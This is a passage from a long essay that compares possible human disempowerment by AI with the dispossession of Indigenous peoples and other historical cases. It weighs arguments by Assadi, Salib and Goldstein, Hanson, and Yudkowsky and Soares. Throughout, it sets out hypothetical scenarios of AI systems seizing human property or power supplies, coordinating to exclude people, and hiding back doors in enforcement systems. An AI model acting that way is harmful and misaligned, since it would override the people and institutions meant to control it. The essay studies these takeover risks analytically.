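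Hadshar sees some hope because many people still have a little leverage each. If AI made it easy for them to find one another and agree on demands, a majority could act faster than it ever has. She worries that the same tools would also help a small group planning a coup.

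## Would AI systems respect human property and law?

People who could no longer bargain with their labor might still live on income from what they owned, such as dividends or rent, as long as AI systems and the people commanding them obeyed property law. Writers on AI disagree about whether very capable systems would have any reason to obey it, and several cite the history of conquest.

Guive Assadi gives a hopeful answer in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals of their own should be able to own property and earn wages. His main argument has three steps.

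1. Property rights solve a coordination problem. People can plan and invest because they know who may use what and who keeps the profit.
2. Anyone who takes one group's property gives other owners reason to think they may be next. They then work and invest less, which makes everyone poorer, including the taker.
3. AI systems that owned property under the same law as people would therefore lose something by taking human property, even if people did no useful work and could not fight back.

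Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's property, worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that no American would feel their own property was safe afterwards. But in 1955 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government owed the Tee-Hit-Tons nothing for timber it sold from land they claimed in Alaska, and other Alaskans' property stayed secure.

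Assadi's evidence for the second step is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and seized crops from peasants between 1918 and 1921. On episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But civil war caused part of this collapse, and the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner in the country. Japan is a closer match for a society that takes from people who live on rent. After the Second World War, its government, under American occupation, made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The former tenants became secure owners, and the economy grew very fast for the next two decades.

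### How costly would a seizure have to be?

Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI systems took the human share, other owners' loss of confidence would destroy a share *d* of all wealth. The AI systems would have 1 − *h* if they left human property alone and 1 − *d* if they took it. They would lose by taking it only if *d* were larger than *h*.

Seizing human property would leave AI systems worse off if it destroyed a larger share of the world's wealth than people owned. If people owned half, the seizure would have to destroy more than half of all wealth, but if they owned 2 percent, the damage of a mild recession would be enough to make it a loss. Human property would therefore be safest once it was a small part of the economy, much as Indigenous communities in Michigan were safer on land that few settlers wanted.

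### The conditions Assadi sets

Assadi accepts that AI systems could protect one another's property and leave people out. He considers three ways they might draw that line.

A single AI system would not need property rights if it became so capable that it depended on nobody. This might happen through a software explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate. In a model Assadi uses, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. He puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because the supply of chips would stay fixed while it happened.

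AI systems might also coordinate so well that they could rob people without any system worrying that it would be robbed next. Assadi doubts this, because neural networks are hard to inspect and a system built to enforce a treaty could contain a hidden back door. Finally, AI systems might respect only each other's property, simply because they are all AI systems. He thinks this is more likely if people deny AI systems rights, which would give them a shared grievance.

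All this depends on AI joining the economy gradually, while people and AI systems still need each other. In early January 2026, Assadi wrote that AI was not ready to replace even junior programmers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so the period of mutual need may be shorter than he expected.

### How one breach could lead to others

On the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan suggested that AI systems could adopt a simple rule that those who do useful work keep their property and idle owners lose theirs. Assadi answered that most AI systems would expect newer ones to make them obsolete, so they would not want that rule either. Even systems that would never become obsolete might hesitate, because weaker ones could refuse to work for them.

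Filan's more damaging objection is that one breach can lead to others. He imagined many AI systems, each with perhaps a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 39 percent with 100 systems and 92 percent with 500. Assadi's argument requires many AI systems, so that none can ignore the rest, but a larger number also makes a first theft more likely.

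Assadi agreed that there would be less reason to hold back once taking had begun, and called this "somewhat concerning". He hopes AI systems would police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States could hardly have policed its own president, Andrew Jackson.

A company has little reason to pay for an AI that keeps its own wages, so Assadi expects companies to train systems that choose to hand over most of them. Filan pointed out that a company able to do that could probably train an AI to do whatever it wanted, and people would then hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi replied that later systems might drift from the values of the first ones. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 5 to 10 percent with his proposal and perhaps twice that without it. Both figures are guesses,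 and even the lower one is high for a plan meant to keep people safe.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. In their model, peace depends on people and AI systems having something to gain from trading with each other.

The model starts with a conflict in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

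| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein doubt that promising not to shut AI systems down would solve this. People would have to give something up to keep the promise, and AI systems would have reason to expect them to break it.

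Enforceable contracts let the two sides make small trades, such as computing power for a vaccine, with each trade worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking, so each also needs some confidence that the other won't attack.

The calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that including it would generally just require more trades, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each side valued every trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000.

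People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would lose her $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and save the chips for more valuable work.

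But the argument would fail if the AI were short of energy, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. Indigenous hunters in North America were in a similar position. They supplied the fur trade for generations, but in many places settlers came to want the land more than merchants wanted the furs.

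Assadi's argument does not depend on people being useful, so it would still apply after human work had lost all its value. That makes it the more relevant of the two arguments for a fully automated economy.

### Shared law, or a law that leaves people out

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the case in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that someone choosing a country to retire to cares less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they will respect a newcomer's property. If robots settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on the same blog, he adds that modest savings could support many descendants if property stayed secure.

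Hanson's comparison leaves out protections that retired people abroad have. They can usually go home, their own government can complain on their behalf, and many host countries want their money. Hanson himself mentions the danger that newcomers, if let in in large numbers, might vote to overturn the law.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reject this hope in an online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They think AI systems could respect one another's property and take ours without contradiction, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hen. If AI systems could inspect one another's minds, they might not have to guess which of them were trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make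 all the big decisions, and predict that the human residents would soon be in charge.

Assadi's partial answer to the comparison with hens and mice is that animals, unlike people, cannot understand an offer. Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach just because he could never understand its accounts. But Amazon and the ice cream seller both answer to a government stronger than either. Yudkowsky and Soares offer better evidence when they remark that people did not respect the property of other cultures "until relatively recently". The Cherokees understood property, courts and treaties, and they still lost their land.

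### India's princes and the Aztec nobility

Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything. He notes that under British rule some Indian royal families kept lands they had held before, and that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after Spain conquered Mexico.

Both statements are broadly right. In 1947 more than 560 princely states covered about two-fifths of British India. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés granted a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma the tribute and labor of the town of Tacuba. But both examples involve ruling families. Most people in central Mexico had no such protection, and the Indigenous population fell by well over half in the century after the conquest, mostly through disease.

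India offers some support for Assadi's claim that taking from one owner alarms others. In the 1840s and 1850s Britain annexed several princely states, including the large kingdom of Awadh in 1856. Anger and alarm over these annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Britain then promised to respect the remaining princes' rights and mostly stopped annexing their states.

However, the conquerors in these cases also needed the people they had conquered. Assadi says the Spanish kept Aztec royals in place because it made Mexico easier to run. He also says an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded the Mongols to tax the farmers of northern China instead of killing the population and turning the land into pasture. An economy run entirely by AI would not need people as taxpayers or local rulers, so this reason to spare them would not apply. Settlers needed Indigenous labor much less than these conquerors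 needed their subjects, so settler states are the closer comparison.

### Was Indian removal irrational?

Assadi treats Jackson's removal of the Cherokees and other eastern nations as an irrational departure from a better policy. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming, which would leave them with land to spare. The United States could then buy most of it without harming them.

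Jefferson's own letters are less benign. In *Jefferson to Harrison*, a February 1803 letter to the governor of Indiana Territory, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading houses, because once their debts exceeded what they could pay, "they become willing to lop them off by a cession of lands". The historian Michael Leroy Oberg thinks this letter best sums up Jefferson's Indian policy. Jefferson also predicted that the tribes would either become US citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. If a tribe went to war, he thought, taking all its land and driving it across the river would set an example to others. Removal was already part of Jefferson's thinking, although Jackson pursued it far more aggressively. Assadi accepts that Jefferson's plan involved "semi-coerced" sales and calls it economically rational, though not just.

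His claim about Jackson is stronger if it concerns the country as a whole. According to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of the historian Claudio Saunt's book, the federal government budgeted $500,000 for removal and spent about $75 million. A library summary of Saunt's *Unworthy republic* also says that removal was not inevitable, that southern slave owners supported it and that Wall Street financed it. Planters and investors could therefore gain from a policy that was a bad bargain for taxpayers. AI companies, or particular AI systems, might likewise profit from a seizure that left the wider economy worse off.

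Removal also shows how far the danger from one breach can spread. Within about ten years, the government had also moved most of the Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and Seminoles, and many smaller nations. But white Americans still trusted their own land titles, and an account that Saunt quotes describes capital flowing into the Lower Mississippi Valley after removal. The danger spread to other Indigenous nations but largely not to white Americans, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. If AI systems robbed one group of people, other people would have good reason to worry, but other AI systems might not.

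The Creeks' history counts against one reply Assadi could make, that the nations never belonged to the same property system as the settlers. A treaty of 1832 gave each Creek household in Alabama 320 acres, which the family could sell or keep. Speculators cheated many of these families, sometimes by hiring people to impersonate the owners before the officials who approved sales. In 1836 the army forced most of the Creeks out of Alabama.

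### Tasmania

Assadi finds Tasmania, an island south of mainland Australia that British settlers reached in 1803, the closest case to total and rational expropriation. He writes that the Tasmanians had lost most of their technology during about 12,000 years of isolation and had no authorities who could negotiate. He also compares them to humans of half a million years ago, but this cannot be right because our species had not yet appeared. Researchers also dispute the claim that the Tasmanians could no longer make fire.

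The fighting was worst between 1824 and 1831. Historians estimate that it killed more than 200 colonists and perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, out of a population of several thousand in 1803. The Aboriginal bands were weak by European standards, but they made settlement dangerous enough that the governor tried to drive them out. In 1830 he sent about 2,200 men across the island, who captured two people.

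George Augustus Robinson, working for the governor and traveling with Aboriginal guides, then persuaded most of the survivors to stop fighting and go to Flinders Island, which the army had not managed to do. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with Robinson and the governor and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds takes that agreement seriously as a kind of treaty. If he is right, Tasmania is another case of a broken promise as well as of a very large gap in technology.

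About 200 people went to Flinders Island, and only 47 were left when the government moved them in 1847. Most of the dead had caught pneumonia, influenza or other diseases, and poor housing and food made matters worse. When a woman named Truganini died in 1876, colonists announced that the Tasmanians were extinct.

Assadi repeats this in a milder form, saying that Aboriginal Tasmanians are "basically extinct" apart from one small population descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. He doubts that most others who claim Aboriginal descent have it. But Aboriginal families survived on the islands of Bass Strait and in Tasmania itself. One family descends from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who recorded songs in her own language in 1899 and 1903. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Some Aboriginal organizations dispute who should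 count as Aboriginal, but not that these families exist. In 1995 Tasmania's parliament returned twelve pieces of land to the Aboriginal community.

Tasmania's history still supports Assadi's main point about it, since the settlers took almost everything. But Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, though outsiders had declared them extinct, and so could later win back some land.

### Owning is not governing

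If every AI system honored every human property right forever, a family could live in its house, keep strangers out, sell its shares and spend the money. People could pool their savings to pay for schools, churches and clubs. They might buy a whole town and write rules for its residents.

But the owners of the town would still need permission from whoever made the law. They could not set its criminal code, run its courts or decide whether the country went to war. They would be in much the same position as the Gwich'in of Venetie, who own their land but cannot tax outsiders who work on it.

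Immigrants without citizenship already live under such an arrangement in the United States. Salib and Goldstein note that they have enforceable contracts and property but cannot vote in federal elections. Governments seldom tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. People who lived entirely on dividends would have less protection, because they would have no work to withhold.

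Owners can also lose their property without anyone breaking the law, as many Native families did under allotment. Assadi himself expects AI systems to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest the money. As people's share shrank, AI systems would gain less by seizing it, but people would also have less money to influence the law.

One alternative is to let AI systems own property but allow only people to vote. Salib and Goldstein's framework makes no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights. Keeping the vote would give people a formal way to change the law, which property alone does not. But their government would still depend on AI systems for most of its revenue and much of its staff, so it might find the AI systems' wishes hard to ignore.

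Property can be insecure without political power, as India's princes found. When they gave up their states after independence, the new constitution guaranteed them yearly payments, free of income tax. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution and ended the payments. The princes kept many of their palaces, and few other Indians objected, since the payments went to several hundred families who no longer governed anyone. People living on dividends from an economy run by AI systems could end up in much the same position.

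## Where the comparison fails

India's princes, the Cherokees and the Aboriginal Tasmanians all lost power to other human beings. Anyone who lost power to AI systems would lose it to something nonhuman that people had created. Some of the differences between the cases make people's prospects better than the history suggests, and others make them worse.

### Epidemics and numbers

Estimates of the Indigenous population of what is now the mainland United States in 1492 run from about 2 million to more than 5 million. The 1900 census counted about 237,000. Disease was the largest cause of the decline. In 1837 smallpox reduced the Mandan of the upper Missouri from about 1,600 people to fewer than 200. Such epidemics killed hunters, fighters and the elders who knew a nation's law, sometimes just when the nation needed them to deal with settlers.

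AI has no direct counterpart to the population collapse that Indigenous nations suffered. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen, but that would be a sudden catastrophe rather than a gradual loss of control. Otherwise, about eight billion people would face powerful AI with their schools, courts and armies intact. This is a reason for hope, because in most of Asia and Africa, where European rule brought no comparable collapse, colonized peoples stayed in the majority and eventually regained independence.

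But the balance of numbers also depended on how many newcomers arrived. In The Pinky Show's interview *What is settler colonialism?*, the historian Patrick Wolfe described Indigenous people as "demographically overwhelmed". If disease had killed nobody and 5 million Indigenous people had lived in the United States in 1890, beside the 63 million other people there, they would still have been only about 7 percent of the population. This calculation understates their share, because larger nations would have slowed the settlers down. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who has written about the Spanish conquests, suggests that the East Coast might look different today if 20 times as many people had lived there when colonists came. Still, a company can copy an AI system far faster than ships could bring settlers, so people could become a small minority of the world's workers and decision-makers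 without anyone dying.

### What settlers wanted and what AI might want

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) built an influential theory on the fact that settlers, unlike the British in India, wanted land more than labor. He argued that this gave settler states a lasting interest in "elimination", which for him included removal and assimilation as well as killing. Assimilation serves that interest because a child who grows up no longer counting as Indigenous has no claim to the land.

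Wolfe called invasion "a structure not an event" because the pressure on Indigenous peoples continued long after the first conquest. Allotment, boarding schools and termination all fit that description. The recovery since 1970 fits it less well, since a state with a permanent interest in eliminating tribes would probably not have given them their own clinics and courts. *A Structure, Not an Event* (Kauanui, 2016) defends the theory but objects to how other scholars use it. Kauanui stresses that Indigenous peoples "exist, resist, and persist", and warns that studying only the settlers can become another way of eliminating Indigenous peoples.

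AI companies today are more like the British in India than like settlers, because they need customers, staff, human writing to train on and permission to build data centers. If AI came to do nearly all work, the companies would need most people much less but would still want energy, minerals and land, so their interests would be closer to those of settlers.

It would still help people that a company can put a data center almost anywhere with power and a network connection, whereas a farmer wanted a particular valley with good soil and water. Data centers used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Many communities might therefore be left alone for a long time, as some Indigenous communities were in Michigan, until the industry grew enough to compete with them for power.

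It is much harder to say what AI systems themselves would want. If, as one view holds, they have no wants beyond their instructions, then what matters is what their owners want. A ruler with an AI workforce might still enjoy having admirers or subjects, which would be a reason to keep people comfortable but not to let them govern themselves.

### People build the other party

Being stronger at the start did not protect Indigenous nations. In the winter of 1609–10, hunger and a siege by the Powhatan reduced the English colony at Jamestown, Virginia, to about 60 people. The Powhatan numbered perhaps 15,000 and could probably have destroyed the colony, but they did not know how many more English people would come.

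People design the AI systems, and this has no precedent. They choose what to train the systems to do, how many copies to run and what the law lets them own. Assadi, for example, told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that he would not give property rights to systems like Claude Opus 4.5. A Powhatan council could not have decided what the English colonists wanted, or whether English law would allow those colonists to own a farm.

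People can also decide not to build a more capable AI system, although the main companies and governments would have to agree to stop. *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (Atalay, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) advised scientists who search for extraterrestrial life to recognize that all life has a right to refuse contact, which few Indigenous nations could do for long.

People's ability to shape AI through training is probably the most hopeful difference, but it helps some people much more than others. A few companies and governments make most of the choices about AI, so most people have little more say over how a model is trained than the Sioux had over Custer's orders. Training also does not reliably produce the behavior developers intend. As AI does more of the work of building its successors, people will have fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

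### Citizenship, votes and shared humanity

Settler states eventually made Indigenous people citizens. In 1924, Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States, though some states kept them from voting for decades afterwards. Canada gave all First Nations people the federal vote in 1960, and Australia gave it to all Aboriginal people in 1962. In 1967, over 90 percent of Australian voters agreed to let the federal government make laws for Aboriginal people and to count them fully in the census.

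Indigenous peoples could also appeal to principles the majority claimed to hold. Tuck (2009), in *Suspending Damage*, recalls that the United Nations adopted its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 143 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four had changed their position by the end of 2010. The declaration is not binding, so endorsing it committed them to little, but it gave Indigenous groups a text to quote against governments.

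People could make the same appeals to a human ruler who commanded AI, and might still have votes. If AI systems answered to no one, people might have neither a vote nor a common ancestry to appeal to. That is a serious disadvantage, though its size is uncertain, because shared humanity did little for the Sioux in 1876, when Congress stopped paying for their food. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers try to train them to care about people, so some of them might treat people better than settlers treated the Sioux. Nobody knows whether the effects of that training would last once the systems no longer needed human approval.

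Indigenous people could also rise within the settler state. Charles Curtis, a member of the Kaw Nation, became vice president of the United States in 1929. Humans may have no similar way to join the more powerful group if that group is made up of AIs. Assadi suggested to Filan that technology might upgrade people enough to keep taking part in the economy. Filan doubted this, because an AI is easier to inspect and change than a brain. Even if some people could be upgraded, that might not help the rest. For example, Curtis, as a congressman, sponsored the 1898 act that broke up tribal governments in what is now Oklahoma.

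### Years instead of generations

Most Indigenous nations lost their power over several generations. AI could change the balance within a few years, leaving people much less time to adapt. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte quotes the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who blames much of her people's difficulty on the "speed and intensity" of change. She was speaking about climate change, which arrived while Inuit were still adjusting to earlier upheavals.

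In California, change came so fast that Native nations had no time to learn American law or find allies in Washington. They had barely begun to negotiate when miners took their land. The Native population fell from about 150,000 shortly before the gold rush of 1848 to about 30,000 in 1870. Recovery was slow elsewhere too, and reservation incomes took about 15 years to start rising after the self-determination act.

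On balance, the faster pace of change with AI makes the outlook worse, though it has one advantage. Powell's condition implies that a sudden jump in one side's strength is more likely to provoke a fight than a series of small shifts. Rapid progress in AI would therefore be more likely to cause an open confrontation while people still had working governments and remembered how to run them. But they would have to notice and act within a few years, and legislatures often take that long to pass one major law.

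### Rival powers

Indigenous nations in eastern North America had more leverage while they could turn to rival European powers. Greenland got extra money from Denmark in 2025 after the United States showed an interest in the island. Companies and countries now compete over AI, which gives some people more room to bargain.

Rival powers helped an Indigenous nation only while they needed it. Britain, for instance, abandoned its Indigenous allies after Fallen Timbers to avoid a war with the United States. If competing AI developers no longer needed people as workers, customers or voters, each would have little reason to protect people from the others. Competition also pushes each developer to automate faster.

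People might still be useful allies if they could do damage. Assadi pointed out to Filan that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on a much stronger enemy. Filan added that the more valuable the AI systems' property was, the more people could destroy, unless the systems were also much better at guarding it. A rival might pay for this help, but the work would be dangerous, and the Indigenous allies of European empires usually did badly in the peace treaties.

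### What the evidence leaves out

Historians know most about the nations that survived. The Beothuk of Newfoundland mostly avoided Europeans, signed no treaty and had no European ally. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829, and much of what historians know about her people comes from her drawings and conversations. A study based on treaties, court cases or censuses would miss the Beothuk almost entirely.

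This can make a harmful feature look helpful. Suppose 100 nations have strong councils and 100 do not, and that strong councils make nations resist longer, so more of those nations are destroyed. The numbers below are invented.

| | Strong council | No strong council |
|---|---|---|
| Nations at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Destroyed | 40 | 10 |
| Survive | 60 | 90 |
| Govern themselves today | 30 | 36 |
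| Share of survivors that govern themselves | 50% | 40% |
| Share of all nations that govern themselves | 30% | 36% |

In this example strong councils do harm, but someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that they help. Much of the best evidence on self-government has the same weakness. Dippel compared reservations, and Chandler and Lalonde compared existing First Nations communities, so neither study includes nations that disappeared. The results are still useful to a people that has survived so far and wants to govern itself, but they are weaker evidence about how to survive.

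Writers also make the opposite error and declare a living people extinct. Kauanui describes research by the historian Jean O'Brien, who read more than 600 local histories from Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island. The local historians insisted that the region's Indians had died out, even though many still lived in the towns they were describing. They dismissed these residents as too mixed to be real Indians, which also helped to defeat Indian claims to land. Connecticut's Mashantucket Pequot won federal recognition in 1983, more than three centuries after the English had tried to abolish their name.

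The cases are not independent either. Judges in New Zealand in 1847, Canada in 1973 and Australia in 1992 all drew on US Chief Justice Marshall's opinions about Indigenous land, so the similar conclusions of courts in these four countries are weaker evidence than if each had reached them separately. The results also depend on when the comparison is made. A scholar who compared the same nations in 1950 would have found hardly any successes, and one who compares them in 2100 may find that some of today's successes have failed.

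### Using other people's history

A different kind of objection is that the comparison treats Indigenous peoples as a symbol of defeat, or as a tool for thinking about someone else's problems. This objection could be made against Kulveit and colleagues, who briefly use Indigenous cultures as a "vivid example" of what could happen to humanity and then go back to AI.

Several Indigenous scholars have made related criticisms, though they were not writing about gradual disempowerment. Eve Tuck, whose family comes from St. Paul Island in Alaska, objects to what she calls damage-centered research, which records a community's pain to win money or reforms for it. She doubts that it works reliably and fears that it leads people to see themselves as broken. Even communities that are "broken and conquered", she writes, "are so much more than that". Whyte, who is Potawatomi, notes that many people imagine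 climate change as a future disaster in which ecosystems collapse and whole populations have to move. His ancestors went through this when the United States forced many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, so stories that place the catastrophe in the future leave them out. He also criticizes allies who cast themselves as the heroes who will save Indigenous peoples.

The idea that the newcomer is more "advanced" is suspect too. Atalay and colleagues told the scientists searching for alien life that this assumption was "forged in the fires of settler colonial violence". They argue that being good at one thing, such as sending signals across space, does not make a whole society superior. *Decolonial AI* (2020), which applies theories about colonialism to AI, also warns against grand historical narratives of injustice and against "speaking for the oppressed".

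These criticisms are a good reason to study what Indigenous nations did as well as what others did to them. The Nisqually who went to jail for fishing and the Tsilhqot'in who sued for their land belong in the comparison as much as the Trail of Tears does. The comparison should still include the damage, because it is the evidence that broken promises and withheld food have consequences. Tuck herself says there was a time and place for research on damage. She also quotes her friend Sandy Grande, an Indigenous scholar who sees some of these accounts as stories about colonization more than about damage.

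Indigenous scholars also draw general lessons from colonial history. Atalay warned the scientists that good intentions had often ended in disaster when Europeans met Indigenous peoples. The same working group later wrote *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide* for a wider audience in The Conversation. If that history can inform a meeting with aliens, it can reasonably inform how people deal with AI.

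The harder part of the objection concerns who benefits. According to Scientific American's *Cultural Bias Distorts the Search for Alien Life*, Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonization should mean undoing actual colonization, not serve as a metaphor for other causes. AI is already changing Indigenous peoples' lives. In an essay republished as Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga considers whether AI will be a new colonizer. He fears that it could speed up the loss of Indigenous languages, and he found that international codes of AI ethics rarely discussed Indigenous rights. The objection is fair when a writer on AI risk uses this history but ignores these present concerns.

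### Conquistadors

Other historical episodes fit parts of the AI problem better than the settler states do. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, compares three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war and an epidemic, and captured the emperor by trickery. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

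In the Spanish conquests, tiny forces won quickly by recruiting one local group against another, whereas settlers won mainly by arriving in large numbers. The Spaniards also fought among themselves during the conquests, so rivalry between AI systems might not protect people. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the AI advisers end up in charge.

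Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology and more experience of this kind of campaign. Disease probably deserves more weight than he gives it. He replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. But Albuquerque held ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them. Kokotajlo also writes that the Spanish went on to betray their allies. That is broadly true, but Tlaxcala, the most important ally, gained some lasting benefit from choosing the winning side early. It kept its own Indigenous council for most of the colonial period, and its people never had to work for a Spanish lord under the system imposed on their neighbors.

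### The East India Company

A settler state is a government from the start, but a company can become one. In *Efficiency − or empire?*, the political scientist Allison Stanger compares today's technology firms with the East India Company, which England's queen chartered in 1600 to trade in the Indian Ocean. The company gained the right to mint money for the Crown in 1677 and later ruled most of India. Stanger saw a similar pattern in Elon Musk's work for DOGE in 2025, when his staff gained access to federal payment systems while his companies held government contracts.

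In a later essay, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, she writes that the company was collecting taxes from about 20 million people by 1765, and that the change was so gradual few contemporaries noticed it. It is hard to accept that so few noticed, because the company won the right to tax Bengal after its army defeated the region's rulers in two major battles. Musk also left the government within months, which suggests that a president can still remove a powerful businessman more easily than Bengal could remove the company.

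The comparison is more useful for understanding governments at home. The historian William Dalrymple, quoted by Common Dreams, writes that about 40 percent of members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company. Parliament still brought the company under control in stages, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, but Indians remained under British rule for another 89 years. If a government took control of an AI company that had grown too powerful, power might likewise pass to the government without returning to the public.

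### Åland

Åland is a group of islands between Sweden and Finland with about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. After Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders asked to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland, which had to guarantee their language and self-government. Finland has more than 180 times as many people as Åland, but the arrangement has lasted for over a century and continued after the League dissolved.

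Finland cannot change Åland's autonomy law unless two-thirds of Åland's parliament agrees, a protection that no US tribe has. The islanders also restrict who may buy land, so outsiders cannot easily outnumber them. Åland shows that a much stronger state can accept a weaker people's veto and respect it for generations.

Finland had unusually good reasons to keep its word to the Åland Islands. It was a new country with Russia next door, it wanted good relations with Sweden, and it had many other Swedish-speaking citizens. It had little to gain from breaking its promise over a few islands. A small country might win similar guarantees about AI from a larger one while other countries watched, but humanity as a whole would have no third party to take its side.

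### Hong Kong

Britain and China agreed in 1984 that Hong Kong would return to China in 1997 and keep its own courts, economy and way of life for 50 years. The treaty was registered with the United Nations, and the city had respected judges and a rich, well-educated population. Unlike the settler states' promises, China's had an end date, and China already claimed sovereignty over the territory when it made the promise.

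For some years the promise worked fairly well. In 2003, about half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the Hong Kong government dropped it. But the city's economy shrank relative to mainland China's, from about 18 percent of its size in 1997 to less than 3 percent in 2020, so Beijing had less and less to lose by overriding the promise. China's legislature also had the final say on what Hong Kong's constitution meant. After huge and sometimes violent protests in 2019, it imposed a much tougher security law in June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong. The next year it cut the share of directly elected seats in the city's legislature from half to less than a quarter.

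Britain called this a breach of the treaty but could do little except offer many residents a way to move to the UK. Most people in Hong Kong kept their homes, savings and jobs but lost much of their say over the city's future. This happened without an epidemic, a wave of settlers or a seizure of land, so Hong Kong is a closer precedent for relative disempowerment than most settler cases.
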